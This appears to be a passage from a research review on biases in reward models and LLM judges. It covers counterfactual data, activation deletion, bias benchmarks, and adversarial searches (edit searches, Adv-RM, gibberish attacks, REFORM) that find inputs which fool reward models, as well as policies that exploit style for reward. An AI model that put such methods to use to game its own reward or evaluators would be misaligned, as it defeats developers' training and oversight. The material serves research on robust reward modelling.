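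In the other task, the safe response is always the better one, and it usually has more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The ties remove every emoji from the safe response. With 500 ties, accuracy was 68.4% for chosen ties and 59.3% for random ones. The model still got nearly a third of the pairs wrong with the chosen ties, even though emojis were the only planted style and the ties targeted them.

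In both tasks, the ties varied exactly the features that the test later reversed. The results therefore show how efficiently ties can remove known spurious features, but they don't show what happens with features that the ties leave unchanged. The hotel task could easily be adapted to test this directly. The ties could replace six of the seven details and leave the building's age unchanged, and the test could then reverse only the link between age and quality.

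## Removing named biases and checking the ones left alone

Developers often notice one bias in a reward model, such as a preference for jargon, and correct only that bias. Measuring the biases they did not target takes little extra work and tests whether the correction transfers. Few studies have done this, and their results are mixed.

### Five biases and their counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, they took 100 questions and built a counterfactual pair of answers to each question, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features, but the researchers judged the vagueness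 pairs themselves because those questions were about language-processing research.

Two figures were computed for each feature. *Skew* is how often a reward model prefers the answer with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is how often its preference differs from the human majority's on the same pair of answers. A reward model can match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated, for instance if it prefers the longer answer as often as people do but on different questions.

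Four public reward models trained on Skywork data preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure about as much, so miscalibration for structure was low. Average miscalibration across the five features was 39.4%.

For each bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on counterfactual pairs in which the feature had been added to the losing answer. The table shows the resulting changes in percentage points.

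| Bias | Counterfactual pairs added | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, with most of the drop coming from jargon and vagueness. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the reward models favored structure about as often as people did and favored sycophantic answers less often than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove. This explanation fits the training data, in which the answer with added structure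 or agreement is always the rejected one.

However, the intervals for both rises and for the gain on length include zero. These intervals may be too wide, because the calculation treats the scores before and after fine-tuning as independent samples, although they come from the same pairs. Even so, only jargon and vagueness show a clear improvement.

Every figure in the table comes from testing reward models on the bias they were trained on, so none is evidence about transfer. Five sets of fine-tuned models and five sets of test pairs make 25 combinations, and the table covers five. The other 20 would measure how training on one bias affects another. For example, the vague answer that Bharadwaj and colleagues print is a series of labelled topics such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges". Training against answers like this could also have reduced the preference for structure,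 but they don't report that comparison.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. Miscalibration fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, while average accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%. These reductions in miscalibration are close to those from training on each bias separately, even though each bias had fewer pairs, so the three corrections seem compatible. They don't discuss how the joint training affected structure and sycophancy, although the run could have shown this.

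### Deleting a bias from the activations

A developer can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests this on five public reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-V2 family, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older model from 2023 based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

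To remove a bias against hedging, they compared two versions of the same answers. One version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other began "The answer is". For each response they took the vector h that the network's final layer produces at the last token. They averaged h over each version, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is a direction p that represents hedging. Before the network computes a score, they replace h with

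h − α (p·h) p

With α = 1, the new vector has no component along p, so the score can no longer depend on it.

Most reward models compute the score from h with a single linear layer, as w·h. This makes it possible to work out what the deletion does to another style. Suppose adding headings to a response moves h by a vector q. Headings then change the score by w·q before the deletion and, with α = 1, by the following amount after it:

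w·q − (p·q)(w·p)

If p and q are perpendicular, the bonus for headings stays the same. Otherwise it can rise or fall. With w·p = 1 and w·q = 0.5, the bonus falls from 0.5 to 0.2 if p·q is 0.3 and rises to 0.8 if p·q is −0.3. This change involves no refitting, unlike the weight shift between correlated styles during training.

Fein and colleagues tested length on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy version of it almost three times as long. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each reward model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one. The last two columns show how many points of accuracy each model lost when the correct answer was hedged, averaged over four sets of questions.

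| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer | Wordy, after deletion | Loss from hedging | Loss from hedging, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

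The oldest model rewarded wordiness, but the other four penalized it. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to the curated data that developers used to remove the preference for long answers. Deleting the length direction closed most of the gap for three of these four models, while deleting the hedging direction worked on all five. Fein and colleagues also found a preference for answers in certain positions in a list, which deletion reduced in only some models.

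Sycophancy was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right, the models preferred the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Deleting an "agreement" direction lowered this rate in many tests, but it also made the models less likely to prefer the user's answer when it was right. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the rate at which the AllenAI model preferred wrong suggestions fell from 50.0% to 36.2%. The rate at which it preferred correct suggestions, on questions it otherwise got wrong, fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. Agreement with the user apparently provides useful information, at least on questions the reward model can't answer alone.

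Fein and colleagues present two biases as new in reward models, the preference for certain positions and a sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models. To measure the second, they calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Part of this could reflect real quality, since the analysis doesn't control for it.

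Fein and colleagues conclude that this style bias, like sycophancy, is too complex to remove by deleting a single direction, but their evidence is weaker than it is for sycophancy. They trained a linear classifier to recognize the style from the activations, deleted the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. In four of the five reward models, the second classifier did little better than chance, much as it did for hedging.

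When Fein and colleagues claim that the correction "generalizes out-of-distribution", they mean that it works for the same bias on new data. For example, they took the length direction from the mathematics problems and removed it while scoring RewardBench 2, which covers many topics. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 in the DeBERTa model but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 in the AllenAI model. They see this rise as the correction working as intended on a model that had learned to penalize length. It could also mean that a correction fitted to mathematics is wrong for other topics. For open-ended questions from AlpacaEval, they computed new length directions from responses to such questions instead of reusing the one from mathematics. They do not report how removing one bias affects another.

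The deletion can still affect untargeted styles by changing the scale of the scores. In one Skywork-V2 model, deleting the hedging direction reduced the average gap between better and worse responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, although accuracy barely changed. If a developer then trains a policy with the same KL coefficient β, differences in quality and style both influence the policy much less. An untargeted bias might look less harmful in that run only because the policy changed less.

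### Biases that remain after correction

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark for 12 biases. Nine apply to reward models. The other three depend on how two responses are presented side by side, so they don't apply to a model that scores one response at a time.

For seven of the nine biases, a language model rewrites both responses in a human-labelled pair, reducing the feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one. For gender and race, the better response gains an opening statement such as "I am a woman". A second language model then discards any pair whose ranking seems to have changed. The score is the percentage of a reward model's originally correct judgments that become wrong. The table shows this score for three reward models, all built on Llama 3.1 8B.

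| Bias | Skywork v0.2 | Skywork-V2 | AllenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 22.2 | 15.5 | 38.2 |
| Citing authorities | 6.6 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Attractive formatting | 46.8 | 20.4 | 35.2 |
| Assertive tone | 21.6 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| Sycophancy | 13.6 | 13.7 | 19.8 |
| Emotional tone | 14.9 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Concrete detail | 18.3 | 7.9 | 18.9 |
| Gender statement | 23.2 | 15.2 | 32.5 |
| Race statement | 24.0 | 21.1 | 39.3 |
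| All nine | 20.6 | 11.4 | 23.3 |

These figures include some noise, because rewriting can flip a close judgment in either direction. For the Skywork-V2 model, 288 correct judgments became wrong and 243 wrong ones became correct, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. The gender and race results are also hard to interpret. An answer that opens with an irrelevant remark about its author is arguably worse, so a lower score doesn't necessarily show prejudice.

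The AllenAI model's results on length seem contradictory. It penalized wordy correct answers to the mathematics problems, but on JudgeBiasBench more than a third of its correct judgments flipped when the worse answer became longer and the better one shorter. "Length bias" may therefore cover several separate biases, such as scoring long explanations higher in conversation and lower in arithmetic. Training against one of these could leave another unchanged or make it worse, even though the developer would believe they had dealt with length bias.

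Eight of the nine rates fell between Skywork v0.2 and V2, and sycophancy stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues credit larger and better-filtered preference data. This suggests that improving the data broadly can reduce many biases together, though the two versions differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

Zhou and colleagues also trained their own reward models. GPT-4o wrote additional losing responses, each containing subtle errors and displaying one of the biases. The training loss pushed the winning response's score above the scores of the original losing response and all the new ones at once. The percentage of flipped judgments fell from 33.3% to 12.2% for a model based on Qwen2.5-7B and from 31.2% to 9.3% for one based on Llama 3.1 8B. Training and testing used the same list of biases, so these figures again measure how well the method removes biases it targets.

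The new reward models also show signs of overcorrection. The Llama model got 77.2% of the original pairs right and 83.7% of the pairs altered so that the worse response had the attractive feature. A model indifferent to the features should do about equally well on both. Filtering the test pairs might have made the altered ones easier, but Skywork-V2 scored about 83.0% on the original pairs and 81.5% on the altered ones. The debiased model has probably learned to treat the features as signs of a bad answer, which could make it underrate good answers that have them.

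One comparison in this study comes closer to measuring transfer. Zhou and colleagues trained other reward models on OffsetBias, an existing dataset of flawed but superficially appealing responses that was not built around this list of biases. Training on OffsetBias lowered the Qwen model's rate from 33.3% to 29.6%, while training on the targeted data with the same loss function lowered it to 14.4%. OffsetBias therefore achieved about a fifth of the targeted data's reduction, and some of that may come from biases that both datasets cover, such as length.

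### Biases that nobody had listed

A benchmark with 12 biases still covers only those researchers thought to include. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for other biases. It studies language models that act as judges by comparing two responses and explaining their choice.

The method starts with seven known biases. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewrites the worse response in each pair to display one of them. When the judge picks the worse response, it has to explain its decision and then elaborate. The stronger model reads these explanations, names the biases that seem to be behind them and merges duplicates. It then rewrites the worse responses in a separate test set to display each new candidate bias. If the judge's error rate goes up, the candidate joins the list and the cycle repeats, up to four times.

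Lai and colleagues validated between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges. These biases include preferences for novel information and for answers that match a source's wording exactly. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the number of validated biases fell from 48 for the 1.5B model to 27 for the 7B model and 19 for the 14B model. On average, the validated biases added 6.9 points to error rates that were already between 37% and 49%.

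The exact counts are not very reliable. A candidate passes if it raises the error rate at all, so some could pass by chance. Two biases with different names may also rely on the same habit, and the rewriting model might make wrong answers more persuasive in ways unrelated to the named bias. Lai and colleagues report running checks which showed that longer responses and altered answers do not explain the effect. Still, the search suggests that a hand-written list covers only part of what can mislead a judge.

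They also trained judges on preference data built from the discovered biases and report that this reduced bias further. This training again targets biases that have already been identified. The search cannot run unchanged on an ordinary reward model, because it depends on written explanations and a reward model outputs only a number.

### How a correction can move other features

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured features that a correction did not target. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the Skywork-V2 Llama reward model and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, and ran each four times.

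Going from no penalty to the strongest one shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and any change in sycophancy was within the margin of error.

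Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected the policy from length to confidence. A simpler explanation is that hedges take up tokens, so a policy under pressure to be brief drops them. The runs without a penalty support this explanation, because confidence did not rise in them even though Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model strongly favors confident answers. Cutting explanations short could also reduce accuracy directly. The experiment shows that a correction can damage features it does not target. It is weaker evidence that a reward model made indifferent to length would cause the same damage, because a penalty on every token rewards brevity, whereas style augmentation is meant only to stop rewarding length.

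Untargeted features can change even if the reward model's weights on them stay fixed. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, each with variance 1 and jointly normally distributed in the starting policy's responses. If length has weight w and its correlation with confidence is ρ, removing the length bonus changes the average confidence of the optimal policy by

−ρ w / β

standard deviations. With w = 0.1 and β = 0.1, confidence rises by 0.3 if ρ = −0.3, falls by 0.3 if ρ = 0.3, and stays the same if ρ = 0. The outcome depends on how the starting policy writes, which a fixed set of test responses from other models does not reveal.

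Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. They construct four cases that share a reward model, correction and test data, and differ only in the starting policy. The correction improves true quality in the first two cases, but in the second it also moves another unwanted feature. In the third it moves such a feature without improving quality, and in the fourth it lowers quality. Every score computed on the test data is identical across the four cases, even if the test includes each response's true quality.

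The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. It also counts any change in another unwanted feature as a side effect, even an improvement. For example, a correction that shortens responses would not be a clean success if it also reduced needless headings. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the policy's own responses before and after a correction, using at least two starting policies. They found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough about untargeted features to confirm a clean success.

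A correlation between two features does not always predict how penalizing one will affect the other. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who described a personal conflict and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, but penalizing length did not significantly change sycophancy in the training runs.

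### Results for untargeted features

The table groups the available results by what happened to features the training did not target. It includes earlier findings on paraphrases, majority claims and lists.

| Outcome | Study | Training targeted | Untargeted feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | Wu and colleagues | Paraphrases | 27 other rewrites | Smaller loss of accuracy in all four categories |
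| Improved | Zhou and colleagues | Flawed but appealing answers (OffsetBias) | Nine biases, some possibly covered | Flipped judgments fell from 33.3% to 29.6% |
| Improved | Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Claims about the majority | Expert appeals, irrelevant information | Models kept their answers more often |
| No clear change | Lamparth and colleagues | Length | Sycophancy | No significant difference |
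| Worsened | Lamparth and colleagues | Length | Stated confidence | Rose from 0.80 to 0.84 as accuracy fell |
| Worsened | Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Claims about the majority | Order of options | Accuracy gap grew by 4 and 12 points |
| Worsened | Zhang and colleagues | Several biases (OffsetBias) | Lists | Stronger preference than in the original model |
| Not reported | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Five biases separately, three jointly | The remaining biases | None |
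| Not reported | Fein and colleagues | Length, hedging, position | Each of the other biases | None |

Some rows are more relevant to style augmentation than others. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained models to answer questions, and Lamparth and colleagues added a penalty during policy training. Among the studies with a result for untargeted features, only those by Wu, Zhou and Zhang and their colleagues concern reward models trained on additional examples. Most of the tests by Wu and colleagues are two-sided.

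The table shows opposite outcomes for OffsetBias, but they are compatible because an average over nine biases can fall while one of them rises. The Skywork v0.2 training data includes OffsetBias, and the Skywork v0.2 reward model's highest rate on JudgeBiasBench was 46.8%, for attractive formatting, almost twice its next highest. The training data also includes many other datasets, so this does not show that OffsetBias was responsible. Training two reward models on the same collection, one with OffsetBias and one without, and reporting each bias separately would show whether it was.

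## Searching for inputs that fool an augmented reward model

An adaptive search builds on whichever changes most raise the score a reward model gives. It therefore tests each model on items chosen for that model's weaknesses, whereas a fixed list tests every model on the same items.

A search can raise a response's score even when most random edits lower it. Suppose the effects of random word edits are normally distributed, lowering the score by 0.2 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Only about 2% of single edits would then raise the score. But a search that tries 256 edits at each step and keeps the best one would gain about 0.08 points per step, or about four points after 50 steps if useful edits don't run out. That is about six times the list bonus in the toy model.

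### Transfer between kinds of edit

Adversarial training expands a model's training data with examples designed to fool it. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether adversarial training against one kind of edit protects against others. They trained their reward models from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two preference datasets, HelpSteer3 and Skywork.

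The test used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one better response and three worse ones. All the reward models ranked these correctly before any editing. Three kinds of search then edited each worse response until it outscored the better one:

- **Character and word edits** insert, delete, duplicate or swap characters or words.
- **Gradient-guided swaps** replace tokens, using the reward model's own gradients to estimate which replacements would raise the score.
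- **Language-model swaps** replace words with others that a separate language model considers plausible in context.

A fourth test inserted an unrelated sentence into the better response and counted any rise in score as a failure.

For most of the training methods, Tamber and colleagues made a damaged copy y′ of each response y and added this penalty to the usual loss:

w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

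The penalty applied only when the damaged copy scored higher than the original, so the reward model could score the damaged copy lower by any amount. Paraphrase training instead penalized any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, as Wu and colleagues did. Another method slightly shifted the numerical representations of the tokens in the direction that increased the loss. A combined version used every method except paraphrase training, which had helped too little to include.

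The table gives the percentage of successful attacks at medium training strength, with the average number of search steps in brackets. No method trained on language-model swaps.

| Training added | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 (97.9) | 95.3 (93.8) | 99.3 (48.6) | 2.33 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 (128) | 94.0 (118) | 98.7 (61.3) | 2.23 |
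| Character and word edits | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71.4) | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76.2) | 2.04 |
| Shifted representations | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (65.8) | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (73.5) | 0.03 |
| Combined | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83.1) | 0.03 |

Paraphrase training barely changed the success rates. The three reductions amounted to two, four and two of the 300 worse responses in the test. The searches took somewhat longer, but this gain did not grow with training strength and had mostly disappeared at the strongest setting.

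Robustness transferred unevenly among the other methods. Training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success of character and word edits by 20 points, but training on those edits cut the success of gradient-guided swaps by only seven. Training on inserted sentences made all three searches harder, even though the insertions left the existing words unchanged. The reward model may have learned to penalize any text that doesn't belong in the response.

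The sentence column isn't comparable with the others because it involves no search. Tamber and colleagues inserted many random sentences into each response and reported the share of insertions that raised the score. If the 2.33% were spread evenly over responses, choosing the best of 100 insertions would raise the score of about nine responses in ten, compared with about 3% of responses at the combined model's 0.03%. The test sentences did not appear in training, but the reward model had trained on the same kind of insertion, so the improvement isn't evidence about kinds of change it had not trained on.

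### Reading the language-model swaps

Language-model swaps are the best test of transfer in this study because every training method left them out. Combined training barely reduced how often the search fooled the reward model, which was still 97% of responses, but it raised the average number of steps from 48.6 to 83.1. Some of that increase comes from counting each failed search as 512 steps. Without the failures, the average rises from about 45 steps to about 70.

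The strongest gradient-swap training did better still, cutting the success rate of language-model swaps to 89.7% and raising the average to 140 steps, or about 97 excluding failed attacks. Both attacks replace parts of a response one at a time, so this is transfer between similar kinds of change, even though tokens chosen by gradients look quite different from words chosen by a language model.

These success rates depend heavily on the size of the search. The search scores 256 candidates at each step and keeps the best 16, for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 candidates per response. Tamber and colleagues also tried a search one-sixteenth as large, though only on a retriever, a model that scores how well a passage matches a search query. With the smaller search, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on the original retriever and 9% of the time on one trained strongly against character and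 word edits. With the full search, the figures were 99.7% and 78%. The smaller search therefore made the defense look nearly complete. The full search pushes most success rates so close to 100% that they hide real differences, so the number of steps the attack takes is more informative there.

A policy in training tries far fewer responses per prompt than this search does. Tamber and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt when they trained policies, while the swap search scored about 12,000 candidates for an average response even without adversarial training. But a policy can carry a habit that raises its reward from one prompt to the next, so it doesn't need to find a new exploit each time. The extra search steps may mean slower reward hacking, but we can't tell from the searches how much slower.

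Some of the successful swaps may also have improved the response. In one printed example, the original response complies with a harmful request, but after 195 swaps it contains a garbled warning that such content is illegal and not allowed. A reward model that scores this version higher is not entirely wrong. Tamber and colleagues similarly note that many single swaps may be valid in context. Even an excellent reward model might therefore fail this test fairly often.

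The number of steps also depends on how far apart the two responses score at the start. The public Skywork-V2 reward model of the same size, built on the same Llama model, was trained on 26 million preference pairs, with no known adversarial training. Language-model swaps fooled it 89.7% of the time and took 180 steps on average, more than twice as many as for the combined model. It may be less sensitive to each edit, or it may score good and bad responses further apart. The 8B version was easier to fool than the 3B one, so larger models are not always more robust.

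### Why paraphrase training looked better on reWordBench

On reWordBench, training on paraphrases reduced the loss of accuracy under 27 other kinds of change, but Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrases gave almost no protection. These results are compatible, largely because the tests measure different things.

reWordBench applies each change regardless of its effect on the score, usually to both responses or only to the prompt. Its results therefore reflect how a typical change affects the ranking. The search edits only the worse response and keeps the changes that help it most. In the earlier calculation, suppose training halves the average drop in score from 0.2 to 0.1 points but leaves the standard deviation at 0.1. The reward model now looks twice as stable under a typical edit, but the best of 256 edits gains 0.18 points per step instead of 0.08. This is an extreme case, since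 a real consistency penalty would probably reduce the spread as well.

The training also differed. Wu and colleagues fitted numerical ratings with a squared-error loss and a heavy penalty, which somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. Tamber and colleagues used preference pairs and a logistic loss. They chose the medium penalty to minimize the loss on ordinary validation data, and aimed to keep that loss no higher than it was without augmentation, even at the strongest penalty. Paraphrase training gave the lowest validation loss of any method in the table. A heavier penalty might have given more protection, but there is little reason to expect this, since there was no trend across the three strengths.

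The separate effects of test, data and objective are still unknown. Running the search on the reward models trained by Wu and colleagues, and reWordBench on those trained by Tamber and colleagues, would help separate them. I think the evidence suggests that paraphrases help with typical changes and much less with selected ones, but this interpretation rests mainly on the difference in tests.

### Policy training with the combined reward model

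Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using 8B reward models with and without combined adversarial training. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts, scoring each comparison from −2 to 2.

With the weaker KL penalty, the policy trained against the medium-strength combined model won 46.3% of comparisons with the policy trained against the ordinary model, lost 42.6% and tied the rest. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. Its average advantages, 0.07 and 0.10 points, were small but statistically significant.

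Better accuracy on ordinary responses could explain part of this gain, because the medium-strength reward model scored about one point higher than the ordinary one on standard benchmarks. But the high-strength model scored almost the same as the ordinary one, and the policies trained with it gained about as much. Tamber and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that robustness itself helped.

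Policies trained against the combined models also stayed closer to the starting model. Tamber and colleagues interpret this as less reward hacking, though a policy can also stay closer because it learns less. The judge's instructions listed style and structure among the criteria, and the comparison did not separately measure length, formatting or tone. A policy could therefore have exploited an attractive style without the judge penalizing it.

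The training examples were also mostly corrupted text. Character edits and gradient-guided swaps tend to produce nonsense, which a reward model can learn to reject without changing how it scores a fluent, well-formatted wrong answer. The penalty would also have to change for style augmentation, because applying it to copies with added bullets would remove any bonus for bullets but would not limit how far the reward model could lower scores for them.

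### Training a policy to find failures

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes Adv-RM, a search method that generates whole responses instead of editing existing ones. It trains a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores above its average for the prompt but a second reward model scores very low. Such strong disagreement suggests that a response is unusual and probably poor.

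The researchers checked this assumption in an artificial setting where they treated a larger reward model's scores as the true quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation for responses written by the adversarial policy (−0.70). Very large disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but for most responses disagreement is a poor predictor of quality.

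In the same setting, rewriting responses in five styles, including Shakespearean English, biblical prose and satire, never produced a successful attack on 128 test prompts. The adversarial policy succeeded on all of them, even under a strict rule that required very low true quality. The result for the five styles may overstate the target's robustness, because the same larger reward model labelled the target's training preferences and judged quality. If both models overrated a style, the test would not have counted that as a failure.

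Adv-RM also worked on large public reward models. In samples of about 50 examples per model, human judges confirmed 100% of its attacks on a 27B Skywork model, 83% on Nemotron 70B and 79% on Nemotron 340B. Some responses repeated the prompt, some contained stretches of gibberish and some had no punctuation. Each reward model had its own weakness.

To repair a reward model, the researchers pair each discovered response with an ordinary, above-average response to the same prompt and label the ordinary one as better. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat the search on the new model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding more pairs than that made the trained policy worse. The researchers suspect overfitting, since the discovered responses are not very diverse.

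With real preference data, the policy kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps with the repaired reward models as with ordinary reward modeling. Training was also more stable than with RRM, which adds responses from other prompts, or with averages over several reward models. In the artificial setting, peak quality was only slightly higher, and the main benefit was that quality fell less as training went on. The policy's responses also grew only slightly longer. The full procedure took about three times as much computing time as standard training.

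Language models judged most of the results with real data, and they can miss failures. For the attacks against Nemotron 70B, Llama 405B agreed that the adversarial response was worse in only 24% of cases, while people agreed in 83%. The researchers acknowledge that adversarial responses may fool language model judges as well as reward models.

### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

Adv-RM stopped finding failures after two rounds, but it depends on the second reward model to give poor responses low scores. The researchers note that it can miss responses that all the reward models wrongly score highly.

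This limitation matters especially for style. The search's objective rewards a high score from the target model but penalizes a high score from the second model roughly ten times as heavily. A list that adds 0.64 points to both scores therefore lowers the objective by about 5.8 points, so training strongly pushes the adversarial policy away from any style that both reward models favor. In the artificial setting, the two models were trained on the same data in a different order, so they probably shared most biases that came from the data, which are the ones style augmentation is meant to remove.

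The researchers also trained a policy in the ordinary way, for three times as long as was best for its quality, and found that it often wrote good responses with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Few of these counted as successful attacks, because they were not clearly worse than the starting policy's responses. Excessive formatting is still a form of style exploitation, but a search for very poor responses would tend to miss it.

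A search can also include unreadable text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran such a search and found gibberish that a top-ranked public reward model scored above GPT-5's reference answers. They did not test a reward model repaired with Adv-RM, so whether that repair would have helped is unknown.

### Using the reward model to guide its own correction

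Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for good responses that the reward model scores low and bad responses that it scores high. Their method, REFORM, uses one policy that tends to write good responses and another, trained on reversed preferences, that tends to write bad ones. As each policy writes, REFORM uses the reward model's scores to choose among the likely next words, favouring low scores for the first policy and high scores for the second. Restricting the choice to likely words keeps the text fairly readable.

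A generated response counts as a failure if it reverses the original ranking, for example if a new good response scores below the original bad one. REFORM adds the failures to the training data with the correct labels and trains a new reward model from scratch. The method needs no list of styles, but it assumes that each policy reliably writes the kind of response it is supposed to. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini and GPT-4 to check this assumption on a sample, and suggest that human labels could improve the data further.

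They compared the search with making random changes and with prompting a language model to vary named attributes. Both alternatives found bad responses that scored too high but rarely found good responses that scored too low, so testing a list of attributes can miss almost all errors of the second kind.

The experiments used two datasets about helpful and harmless responses, Anthropic HH and BeaverTails. Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently. The reported dataset sizes grow by 10%, which is consistent with adding two new responses for each selected pair. Their version of RRM used eight times as much data as the original dataset.

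They then tested four changes: adding unnecessary length, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes lowered REFORM's win rate less than the standard reward model's or RRM's. Capitalization was the exception, where REFORM's results were slightly weaker. This is surprising because the search had produced responses with odd capitalization, so similar examples in the training data did not guarantee robustness.

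It is also unclear how many of the four changes were unseen. Printed examples of the search's output contain misspellings and stray capitals, but Pathmanathan and Huang do not report how often each occurred. By the paper's formula, the changes apply to the preferred response, so the test measures whether good answers lose credit for looking odd, not whether bad answers gain credit from an attractive style. This also limits the comparison with RRM, which targets features that raters favor regardless of the prompt, because few raters favor misspellings.

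Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs per dataset, both differences could be chance. But training from scratch on the combined data was essential. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new examples alone, accuracy on BeaverTails dropped to 51.5%, close to random.

In best-of-16 selection and two kinds of policy training, REFORM gave responses that Gemini rated as slightly less harmful, with similar readability and diversity. Pathmanathan and Huang note that these methods keep the policy close to a starting model that rarely writes misspelled or oddly capitalized text. The policy results are therefore a weak test of how the reward model handles such text. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim robustness to every variation, and they list "different styled paraphrases"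 among the cases that REFORM may not cover.

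## Whether policy training finds the next uncovered feature

Training a policy against a repaired reward model tests the repair under optimization pressure, but a win rate alone does not show whether the policy has learned to exploit another feature. Wu et al. and Tamber et al. both report somewhat better responses with their repaired reward models, but neither tracked which stylistic habits became more common. Doing so requires training long enough for quality to start falling, measuring quality separately from the reward model, and recording what the policy's responses have in common.

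### What policies did once length was controlled

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to reduce length bias, trained two reward models together, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a "bias-only" one with 560 million. Noise added to the small model's input kept it from learning much beyond simple patterns such as length. The two models jointly predicted the preference labels, but policy training then used only the main one. Responses grew 34% longer on average when a policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, and 14% longer when one was trained against the main model. People preferred the second policy's responses in 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

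The small model was not trained specifically to detect length, so it might also have learned other simple cues. Shen and colleagues measured length, fluency, reward scores and preferences, so it is unclear what happened to formatting or tone.

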